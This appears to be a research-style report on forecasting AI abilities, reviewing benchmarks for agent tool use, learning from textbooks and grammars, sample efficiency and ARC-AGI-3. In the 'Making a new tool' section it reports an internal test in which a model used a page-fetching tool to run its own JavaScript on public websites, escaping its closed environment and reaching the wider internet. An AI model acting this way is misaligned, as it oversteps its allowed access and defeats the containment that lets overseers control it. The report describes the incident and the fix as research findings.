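Scores within a row are not always strictly comparable. Toolathlon's makers corrected its tasks and answers in June 2026, and the newer AutomationBench figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison table, in which Google's Gemini beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points. Still, the corrections are unlikely to explain a doubling. Anthropic gives no human score for any of the three tests, so the results show fast progress but not how far AI systems are from human performance.

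Toolathlon also measures consistency. Opus 5 attempted every task three times. It succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks and all three times on 73%, so the outcome varied between runs for about one task in seven. A person who has mastered a program can normally repeat a task they have completed with it.

These scores only partly show that models can learn tools they don't know. LibreOffice and Gmail are so popular that the pretraining data must contain thousands of explanations of how they work, so an agent using them is like the accountant with ten years' experience. OSWorld 2.0 is a somewhat better test, because 22 of its tasks require the agent to follow a tutorial or guideline, such as the one for the expense portal. XLANG Lab found agents weakest on four challenges other than tutorial following, all of which involved recovering or keeping track of information that the instructions don't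 supply.

ProgramBench is more demanding. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation, without the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It may not go online or use tools that reverse-engineer the original. To succeed, it has to read the manual and then experiment, roughly as XLANG Lab's annotators did with unfamiliar software. In Anthropic's September tests, a single agent running Fable 5.1 wrote programs that passed 60% of the hidden tests on average. But ProgramBench uses open-source projects, whose code may well have been in the pretraining data. A cleaner test would use private software written after the model's training ended.

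### Making a new tool

Agents make small tools all the time, because a script written to solve one problem is a tool. Chartography, a test in which models read precise values off 100 specialised charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts, provides a good measure of how much this helps. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the charts, and 86.2% when Anthropic added an image-cropping tool and an environment for running code. The older, weaker Opus 4.8 scored 75.0% with these tools, far more than Fable 5.1 scored without them. Anthropic also found that working on the image with code was often a cheaper way to raise the score than giving the model more time to reason.

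In the largest examples, a model builds a whole system. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports that an Anthropic engineer had the model build an operating system from an empty folder over eight days, using more than 1,000 subagents (copies that each take on part of the job). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Vonk reasonably objects that someone then has to verify what a thousand agents have produced.

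In the operating system's case, a person decided what the tool should be. Human toolmaking often starts earlier, when someone notices a recurring problem and thinks of a device to solve it. A security problem that Anthropic found in internal testing comes closer to that kind of inventiveness. A model with a tool for fetching web pages could construct addresses that made public websites run the model's own JavaScript, outside the closed environment meant to contain the model. This let it send requests anywhere on the internet. The model had found a new use for a tool meant for reading pages, much as people use screwdrivers to open paint tins. Anthropic responded by limiting the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

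### Improvising with physical objects

Researchers have mostly studied physical improvisation in simplified settings. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019) introduced the Virtual Tools game, in which the player sees a flat, simulated scene and a few oddly assorted objects. The player tries to get a red object into a green area by placing one of the objects in the scene, where gravity and collisions determine what happens next. A block might tip a lever in one level and prop up a falling ball in another. Across the 20 levels, some people improved step by step over a few attempts, while others suddenly saw the solution. The game requires little manual or visual skill, so it isolates the ability to foresee what an object will do in a new role.

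*MacGyver* (2023) also removes the physics, posing its 1,683 problems in writing. Human reviewers confirmed that solving them requires using an object in an unusual way. A solver needs divergent thinking to come up with unusual uses and convergent thinking to choose one that achieves the goal efficiently. The researchers gave the problems to people and to language models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

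However, a written plan is a weak test of improvisation. A model may have read that a coat hanger can retrieve keys from a drain, but a person trying it can find that the hanger is too short, bend it differently and try again. The Virtual Tools game includes that kind of feedback, but its world is two-dimensional and players don't handle physical objects. The language models in the MacGyver study are all more than three years old, so we can't infer much about current models from its results.

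More recent evidence comes from simulated robotics, where Vonk reports that Claude's benchmark score rose from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2, released two months later. That is a big improvement, but a robot that succeeds in a simulator may still fail in a kitchen, where wet cups slip and drawers stick. It can also succeed at familiar movements without improvising. A direct test would give a real robot objects it had never handled, take away the obvious tool, and count how many attempts it needed. Without such results, forecasters have much less evidence about physical improvisation than about software.

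### Why software came first

Software suits language models because much of it, such as calculators and databases, accepts requests and returns replies as text. This explains the early successes better than the later ones, since OSWorld was designed around screens and scores on it still rose from 12% to 86%. But even on a desktop, an agent can often avoid the screen. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. GPT-5.5's preference hurt its performance when a condition appeared only on the screen.

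Success is also easy to check in software. The script that marks an OSWorld task can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and a developer can reset a virtual computer and run the task again thousands of times. *cua-speedrun* notes that specialised computer-use models often train in checkable environments that developers generate in large numbers. Physical tasks are harder to repeat, because a robot that drops a jar can't restart from a saved state and someone has to clean up before it tries again.

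Developers also had a commercial reason to do all this. Zapier based AutomationBench on the work its customers already automate, in departments such as sales and finance, and AI companies sell agents that do office work. There is no comparable group of customers for a machine that can retrieve keys with a coat hanger.

### How well did the 2022 expectation hold up?

When *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* appeared in January 2022, the public version of GPT-3 could use none of the tools the paper named. A month earlier, OpenAI had described WebGPT, an experimental version that could search the web. Frontier models now routinely use calculators, search engines and programming environments. The list of human abilities was a better guide here than a trend line would have been. Someone who had followed only GPT-3's arithmetic scores would have predicted better mental arithmetic and might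 never have thought of giving the model a calculator.

Steinhardt's prediction was fairly safe, though, because the tools already existed and connecting them to a model took little code. He also gave no date, so no delay could have proved it wrong.

Whether machines have mastered tools depends on where tool use ends and planning begins. Suppose an agent fills in the expense portal correctly but overlooks the email that changed the claim. One could say it used every tool properly but failed at planning, which Steinhardt listed separately (although he meant planning for goals that take months). On that reading, the gap he described has nearly closed. But an employer who hires someone because they "know Excel" expects a finished spreadsheet. If mastery means finishing the task, the gap was still wide in September 2026, when Fable 5.1 failed to complete 58% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

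The employer's standard is more useful for forecasting because it tracks the work that a machine could take over. It also exposes a gap in the 2022 list, since a forecaster could not have inferred from the phrase "mastery of external tools" that agents would learn to write code and click the right buttons well before they learned to check their own work.

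## Can an AI system learn a field from a single book?

A physics student can work through a textbook chapter by chapter, doing the problems and taking notes on mistakes, and by the end solve problems that aren't in the book. Steinhardt's 2022 list included this ability, and AI systems still mostly lacked it in 2026 experiments. A model with a grammar book in its prompt can translate about as well as a person with the same book. However, models that studied physics textbooks in advance improved on textbook exercises but hardly at all on harder problems.

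### Four ways to use a book

The simplest way for an AI system to use a book is retrieval, in which search software finds a few passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval works badly when the question and the passage use different words. In MIT EECS's *Solving AI's 'Last Mile' Problem*, the computer scientist Omar Khattab describes an analyst searching social media for people annoyed by a new user interface. One of them might write that they love the removal of a button they relied on. A language model could recognise the sarcasm, but search has to finish in milliseconds, so the model can't read every post for every search.

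A developer can instead put the whole book in the prompt. The model can then connect ideas from different chapters, but it retains nothing for the next conversation, and a long book may not fit. One 373-page grammar is more than 300,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Training on the book changes the model's weights, so the model no longer needs the text in its context. But a model that can continue a paragraph about magnetism can't necessarily solve the book's exercises.

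A system studies the book before anyone asks it a question. It might write a summary, invent exercises and attempt them, build an index, or retrain its own weights. Like a student preparing for an exam, it has to decide what will be useful without seeing the test.

The best-known experiments put the book in the prompt, and they use a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

### Translating Kalamang from one grammar

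Kalamang is an endangered language of western New Guinea, and almost none of it appears online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. Models received a grammar of about 500 pages, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs (*Cartridges*, 2025), and had to translate new sentences into and out of Kalamang. Their pretraining had included almost no Kalamang, so they had to learn nearly everything about the language from these materials.

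Tanzer took the test too. According to *True Zero-shot MT*, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference. The human baseline is therefore an open-book score from one determined person, and it doesn't measure how much Kalamang Tanzer remembered.

The benchmark's measure, chrF, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short runs of letters with those in a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the original study's scores for translating English into Kalamang as 45.8 for a language model and 57.0 for Tanzer. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the entire grammar in its prompt, scored 59.1.

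Gemini's lead over Tanzer is too small to mean much. The benchmark has only 50 test sentences in each direction, and when Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its score of 58.2 had a standard deviation of 3 points. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) also describes the test sentences as short and easy, and notes that Tanzer may have learned from them while translating.

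Shaw and colleagues then ran a harder test with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in northeast Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but few digital resources. The test sentences were longer and closer to everyday use, such as advice to put on gloves before using a long grass cutter. GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 with no materials and 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar. A linguist who had the same two books and no significant knowledge of Kanuri scored 19.3. A reader who compared the translations after they were turned back into English usually preferred native speakers' versions to both the linguist's and the model's.

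The person and the machine performed similarly on Kanuri because neither could learn to translate well from the book. Reference grammars describe a language for other linguists, whereas Steinhardt had in mind a textbook written to teach. The linguist also looked up each sentence's words and rules one at a time, and might have done better after a month of study.

### Explanations or examples?

A grammar contains explanations and examples. An explanation might state that the ending *-at* marks the object of a Kalamang sentence. An example might give a sentence about a dog eating a fish, in which the word for fish has that ending, with an English translation. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to a smaller Gemini model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored it with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

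| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provide nearly all of the benefit. Translations into Kalamang still scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with only the examples, but the difference shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word translations.

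The explanations did raise the scores when the model had nothing else. However, Aycock and colleagues could predict each prompt's score from the share of the test's vocabulary that the prompt contained, so the explanations may have helped mostly by mentioning Kalamang words. When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model trained on the examples for about an hour came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

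Shaw and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4.1, which scored 44.7 on Kalamang with the grammar alone, 56.7 with sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. They also cite a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with a dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full grammar book.

This matters for learning a field, because a textbook's explanations are supposed to let a student handle cases unlike any example. Yet the book's explanations didn't help Gemini even on a test of grammar. Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged, and it did at least as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It improved by up to 3 percentage points when Aycock and colleagues added a compact list of the language's grammatical features, taken from a separate database.

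Models can also learn to make better use of reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to translate several little-documented languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries and sample sentences, and often passages from a grammar. The reward was the chrF score of the translation. The model's average score on five languages excluded from training, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27.

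Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy correct translations. It scored higher than reinforcement learning on the varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, that appeared in training (60 against 52), but its average on the five new languages fell to 9. Unlike reinforcement learning, it had taught the model particular languages rather than how to use a reference book. However, the prompts still included sample sentences, so reinforcement learning may have made the model better at using examples but not explanations.

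### Moving the book into the weights

Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, turn a book into thousands of exercises and train a model on them:

1. A language model splits the text into small units, such as single grammar rules.
2. It picks a few related units and writes a question that requires them.
3. It answers the question with only the relevant units in its prompt.
4. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the same answer without seeing the units.

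They applied this to Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, using up to 16,000 generated questions per subject. The subjects were Kalamang, the NBA's rules for trading players, and 30 invented discount rules for a shop. Without the material in its prompt, the trained model roughly matched or beat the original model with the material in its prompt.

This comes closer to what a student does, since the model retains the book's content. But Asawa and colleagues also supply three sample questions, which show roughly what the test will look like. The model also learns from answers it could already produce with the text open, so if it misinterprets a rule while reading, it will memorise the mistake.

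Generating more practice data doesn't always help, either. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to produce extra sentences. Its best method for Kalamang raised chrF++ by 8.8 points to 21.5. For Mandan, a Native American language, scores in most settings fell sharply when the number of samples rose from 15 to 20.

### Studying before the task is known

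Li, Battle and Khattab argue in *Machine Studying* that AI research should treat studying as a subject in its own right. They define studying as work a system does on itself, given a body of text but no preview of the tasks, that helps it when the tasks arrive. The aim is expertise, which shows up as fewer mistakes or faster answers. Speed counts because a system that can answer every question by searching the book for an hour would still benefit from knowing the material.

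In their first experiment, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, agents had to teach themselves a large software library from its internal code alone. The agents then had to answer questions about the library's concepts and complete programming tasks that used it. Study methods included further training on the text, fine-tuning on synthetic data, and writing a cheat sheet once for use on every later task.

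In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) let the system choose how to study. A study agent explores a set of files and tools within a fixed budget, without seeing any of the tasks, and produces whatever materials it predicts will help, such as an index, a guide or a script. A second agent then attempts the tasks with those materials. In the version shown here, the study agent could also use a few ready-made study methods. The scores are averages out of 100.

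| Material | Without study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 100,195 documents for answering research questions (BCP-Grep) | 19.7 | 28.6 |
| Document collection (OfficeQA) | 54.9 | 61.5 |
| A fictional firm's files (Harvey LAB) | 26.0 | 36.6 |
| Data files with instructions (DABStep) | 35.3 | 52.9 |
| Banking, law and consulting projects (APEX-Agents) | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| Simulated apps (AppWorld) | 57.6 | 66.5 |

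Studying helped in every test and reduced the work needed later. On DABStep, an average attempt after studying scored higher than the best of three attempts without it (52.9 against 48.7). But a bigger study budget did not reliably raise scores, and letting the system choose how to study was not always best. On the collection of 100,195 documents, a fixed procedure that summarises documents and sorts them into a hierarchy of topics scored 47.1.

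But Claude Opus 4.8 did the studying, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, did the tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore resemble what a student gains from a good tutor's notes. The experiment shows that preparation can help a system, but not that Haiku could have prepared itself equally well.

*From Knowledge Access to Source Learning* (Fu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns to the same source repeatedly. It first writes notes organised by topic. Then it rereads the source alongside the notes, looks for things the notes don't explain, and decides which topics to study more deeply and which to connect. From software documentation, for example, it might work out that one command only succeeds after two others have run.

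Next the system attempts practice tasks with known answers. When it gets one wrong, it checks whether its notes lacked something the task required. If they did, it rereads the source and rewrites that part of the notes. It never copies the answer into them, because that would teach it the task instead of the subject. This process resembles a course with marked homework much more than it resembles learning through weeks of feedback on a job.

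Fu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on five benchmarks. It came first in 13 of the 15 combinations and beat a standard retrieval system by up to 22.6 points. The models could still consult the source during the test, so these scores measure how much the notes help beyond looking things up.

### From textbook exercises to olympiad problems

None of these experiments tests whether a system can go beyond its book, as the physics student does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, built a benchmark for this. The study material is 11 standard physics textbooks, about 6 million tokens in all, with some 2,000 exercises. Two sets of problems follow:

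- The Application Set has 88 difficult exercises from the same textbooks. Chen and colleagues removed these exercises and their solutions from the study material.
- The Transfer Set has 90 problems from international physics and astronomy olympiads, which are harder than anything in the books.

Chen and colleagues chose the problems by testing Qwen3-8B before it had studied. It failed all eight attempts at every olympiad problem and at every textbook exercise except 15, each of which it solved once. They then applied seven self-improvement methods to it. A problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts gets every part right.

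| How the model prepared | Textbook exercises solved | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 17% | 0% |
| Rewrote its own instructions after reviewing mistakes (GEPA) | 35% | 7% |
| Compiled notes on formulas, strategies and pitfalls (ACE) | 31% | 3% |
| Invented its own problems, without the textbooks (R-Zero) | 30% | 4% |
| Practised, with its most common answer as the key (TTRL) | 29% | 3% |
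| Practised, with the textbook's answers as the key (GRPO) | 28% | 4% |
| Practised, with its own confidence as the reward (Intuitor) | 27% | 6% |
| Trained on questions and answers generated from the text (Bonito) | 21% | 4% |

The best method doubled the score on textbook exercises but solved only about 6 of the 90 olympiad problems, and even that may overstate the improvement. The olympiad problems were chosen because Qwen3-8B had failed each of them eight times, and with eight more tries it might have solved a few by luck without studying. This selection has less effect on the scores for individual parts of problems. Qwen3-8B got 56.4% of the olympiad parts right before studying and at most 58.6% afterwards.

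R-Zero never used the textbooks, yet it did about as well on their exercises as the methods that practised on textbook problems. So much of the improvement probably came from general practice at solving problems, and little from the physics in the books.

Bonito, the only method that trained on material generated from the books' text, made the model much worse. The share of olympiad parts that the model solved dropped to 35%, because the training had made it less likely to reason at length before answering.

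Chen and colleagues argue that the books contain the facts the model needs, but that the model has failed to turn them into skill. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote hints for each olympiad problem, naming the textbook ideas to use and their order without giving the answer. Qwen3-8B solved all 90 problems in the set with these hints, but only because Chen and colleagues had discarded the problems it couldn't solve that way. With hints from another model, GLM-5.1, it solved 56.

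However, the hints give a generous estimate of what studying could achieve. DeepSeek had seen the official solutions, and working out which ideas to combine is much of the difficulty of an olympiad problem. A student who had read all 11 books might need the same help. StudyBench has no human baseline, so we don't know how large the gap between AI systems and people is.

Longer study did not help. The note-taking method made nearly all of its progress in the first 8.5 hours of processor time and then stayed level until hour 62. R-Zero ran for 614 hours and finished below its peak. Chen and colleagues conclude that closing the gap will take a different method. If they are right, it would be hard to predict from trends in computing power when the gap will close.

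Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, gained no more from studying. Running in Claude Code with one attempt per problem, it solved 40% of the olympiad problems without studying and between 33% and 43% after studying, depending on which of three methods it used. The best result was only three extra problems in a single run, which could easily be chance. Two of the three methods made it worse at the textbook exercises. It still had room to improve on the olympiad problems, since it solved 63% of them with the hints.

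### When the model has already read the book

A frontier model's pretraining data probably includes most well-known textbooks, along with lecture notes and forum posts about them. If the model is tested after studying one of these books, a high score may come from what it already knew, and a small gain may only mean that it had little left to learn from the book.

Aycock and colleagues' results show the second problem. A grammar book tripled Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang, a language it had not been trained on. For Nepali, which Gemini could already translate into fairly well, the score went from 42.5 to 42.6. For Guarani, a language of Paraguay that Gemini translated into less well, the book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

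Using an unfamiliar subject avoids both distortions, but only for a while, since a published benchmark can end up in training data. Researchers can check for this by testing the model without any materials. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 on Kalamang in such a test in 2025, so it evidently still knew very little. For Kanuri, Shaw and colleagues scanned a 1981 grammar that nobody had digitised and corrected the text by hand. Other researchers invent a language. Šnajdr and colleagues cite work in which models showed some ability to learn constructed languages from descriptions of their grammar, but struggled with the more complex features.

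StudyBench controls for remembered answers by excluding any problem whose solution Qwen3-8B had memorised well enough to reproduce reliably. But the physics was not new to Qwen3-8B, which could already solve more than half of the olympiad parts. StudyBench therefore measures how well a model becomes skilled in a subject it already partly knows. Despite the filter, Opus 4.7 may have solved some problems by remembering their solutions.

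Samuel and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, compare the same model with and without studied materials, so its prior knowledge affects both results. The fictional firm's files are the strongest case, because a model could have learned about the firm elsewhere only if the benchmark had leaked. Li and colleagues limit the study material to a library's internal code, but a model that had seen the library in pretraining would still have an advantage.

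These experiments don't test the case that Steinhardt described, in which a learner studies an unfamiliar subject from a textbook. Kalamang was unfamiliar, but its grammar book wasn't written to teach the language, and StudyBench's textbooks cover a subject that models already know. In a published field like physics, a developer can partly make up for a model's poor studying by adding more physics to pretraining. This helps much less with a company's internal manuals or a language that one linguist has just described, because there may be nothing to add except the book itself.

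## How much experience does an AI system need to master an unfamiliar task?

The amount of data developers use to build an AI system can be very different from the amount of experience the finished system needs to master an unfamiliar task. Developers pretrain a frontier model on more words than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, but the finished model may work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves. A forecaster who says that AI learns slowly therefore has to specify whether they mean the data used to build the system or the experience it needs for a new task.

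### The data that goes into a model

Children hear about 2 million to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard about 90 million at the upper end. Meta pretrained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 trained on about 11 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many as the child heard.

This comparison leaves out what the child saw. Sight may help explain why children understand physical objects so well, but it can't explain much of the gap in learning language. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain around 2 megabytes a second. That comes to 115 terabytes, while Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes a token, takes up 60 terabytes. But most of the visual data is repetitive, since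 a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and children who are born blind learn to talk without it.

The gap in driving also looks huge. A teenager who practices for 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 900 miles. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had logged 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, nine months before it opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars had driven about 22,000 times as far as the teenager, plus billions of miles in simulation.

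However, Waymo did much of that driving to test its cars, not to teach them. US road crashes kill about one person per 100 million miles driven, so a company needs a very large number of miles to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Teenagers don't have to prove this before they get a license, and new drivers crash often. A fairer comparison would count only the miles the cars needed to learn to drive as well as a new teenager, but that number is hard to work out from the total.

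### Does evolution count as training data?

A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so it can't have learned this mainly from its own experience. Evolution supplied most of the ability, and it must have given human babies something too. If we count our ancestors' hundreds of millions of years of evolution as human experience, people may not be such efficient learners.

But evolution could pass on only a little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and with four possible letters at each position it can hold at most 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and it can't contain traffic rules or the vocabulary of English. Evolution seems to have produced a good learner that starts with some built-in expectations about objects, places and other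 people and learns everything else during its life.

Evolution shaped how people learn, and AI developers shape how their systems learn by trying many network designs and training methods and discarding most of them. Llama 3's total of 15 trillion training tokens doesn't include those failed attempts. Counting the design work for people but not for machines would be inconsistent. When asking how much data a particular learner needs, it makes more sense to leave the design work out of both totals and treat what evolution built in as part of the learner's priors, the *P* in Chollet's formula. Those priors may account for most of an ability like walking or grasping, but they explain much less about reading and algebra, which people invented only a few thousand years ago.

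### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child gets. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, including speech to children, subtitles and simple books. The organisers test its grammar by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They also test how well it understands short texts.

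In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate a child's education by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly failed. A better network design helped much more.

The winners also went over the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that second-round entries generally scored higher when they used more computation, so developers can partly make up for a shortage of data with more computation. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

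BabyLM shows that a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most English grammar. But a 13-year-old who has heard 90 million words can also hold a conversation, follow the rules of a new card game and explain why a joke is funny, and no BabyLM entry comes close to doing these things. Developers need trillions of words to give a model the knowledge and reasoning that make it useful.

### Learning letters and games from a few examples

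*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) compares people and machines on new tasks, with handwriting as one of its two main cases. In an earlier experiment, people saw a single example of a letter from an alphabet they didn't know and had to find the same letter among 20 others. They were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a deep neural network designed for the task. A program that Lake and colleagues had built to treat letters as sequences of pen strokes was wrong 3.3% of the time. It matched people because its designers had built in a good model of what a letter is.

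The other case was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional tester it competed against practised for about two. DQN still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester at *Frostbite*, and later versions that came close to the tester's score needed the same 924 hours.

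Lake and colleagues also noted that a person who knows *Frostbite* can immediately take on a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or barely beating a friend. DQN would have to train again, because it had learned which moves earn points and had no separate model of how the game works. They proposed that machines need some understanding of physics and other minds from the start, and should build causal models of a task instead of only recognising patterns in it.

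DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020, but it used nearly 80 billion frames of experience, or about 42 years of play. Other researchers limited their systems to two hours of play per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which beat the human score on more than half of 26 games under this limit. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended, though it learned the model from scratch.

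So by 2021 machines could match people given the same two hours of practice, at least on the typical game. But people bring knowledge from elsewhere to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognize its ladders, keys and spikes. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20, because much of their speed had come from already knowing what those objects do.

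### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet's ARC puzzles remove most of this advantage and give the solver very little to learn from. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, a solver usually sees three to five pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same transformation. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape.

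People do well on these puzzles but not perfectly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each, ten times as long as the original ones. The average tester solved 60% of these, and panels of experts solved them all.

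For years machines did far worse than people. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, the best open-source entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which the model briefly adjusts its weights on each puzzle's examples. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 did better still by reasoning at great length, which cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

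The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark reopened the gap between human and AI scores. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the benchmark. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, well above the average human tester.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so neither a person nor a model can work out what to do by recognising an object such as a door key.

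The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring, which rewards players for learning from few actions. For each level,

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system takes and *h* is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. If people need 20 actions, a system that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the human number. The formula gives a little extra credit for beating people, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that plays the first four at human speed and never finishes the fifth gets two-thirds of the marks.

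*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that internal computation has no penalty, so a system can think for any length of time before each move. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much experience of a game a player needs, but a poor measure of total effort. The designers aimed for levels that a random player solves less than once in 10,000 attempts, so random play won't get far.

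The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and the typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize therefore says humans can solve 100% of the games, but most individuals can't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The human figure for each level also leaves out everyone who gave up on it. A score of 100% is therefore a high standard, roughly that of someone who finishes every game as quickly as a typical successful player.

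### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the highest-scoring frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Within eight months, the best score had risen to 100%.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (May 2025) | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 68.8% | 0.5% | – |
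| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the foundation's December results, gives 81.2%. With either score, Claude leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

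ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions the September model and people took. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

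Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its planned moves in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize also let it run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. It compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra was building the sort of causal model that DQN had lacked in *Frostbite*.

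Running an AI system on the games still costs far more than paying people to play them. A run of GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### What the setup changes

In the standard setup, a model sees the game, reasons privately, and replies with its next action and any notes to keep. The harness discards the private reasoning after each turn. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. A person working this way would forget their thoughts after every move and have to reconstruct their plan from their notes.

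The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, the model summarises it instead of losing the beginning. Neither setup changes the weights or gives the model any hints about the game. OpenAI found in July that keeping the reasoning and summarising long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

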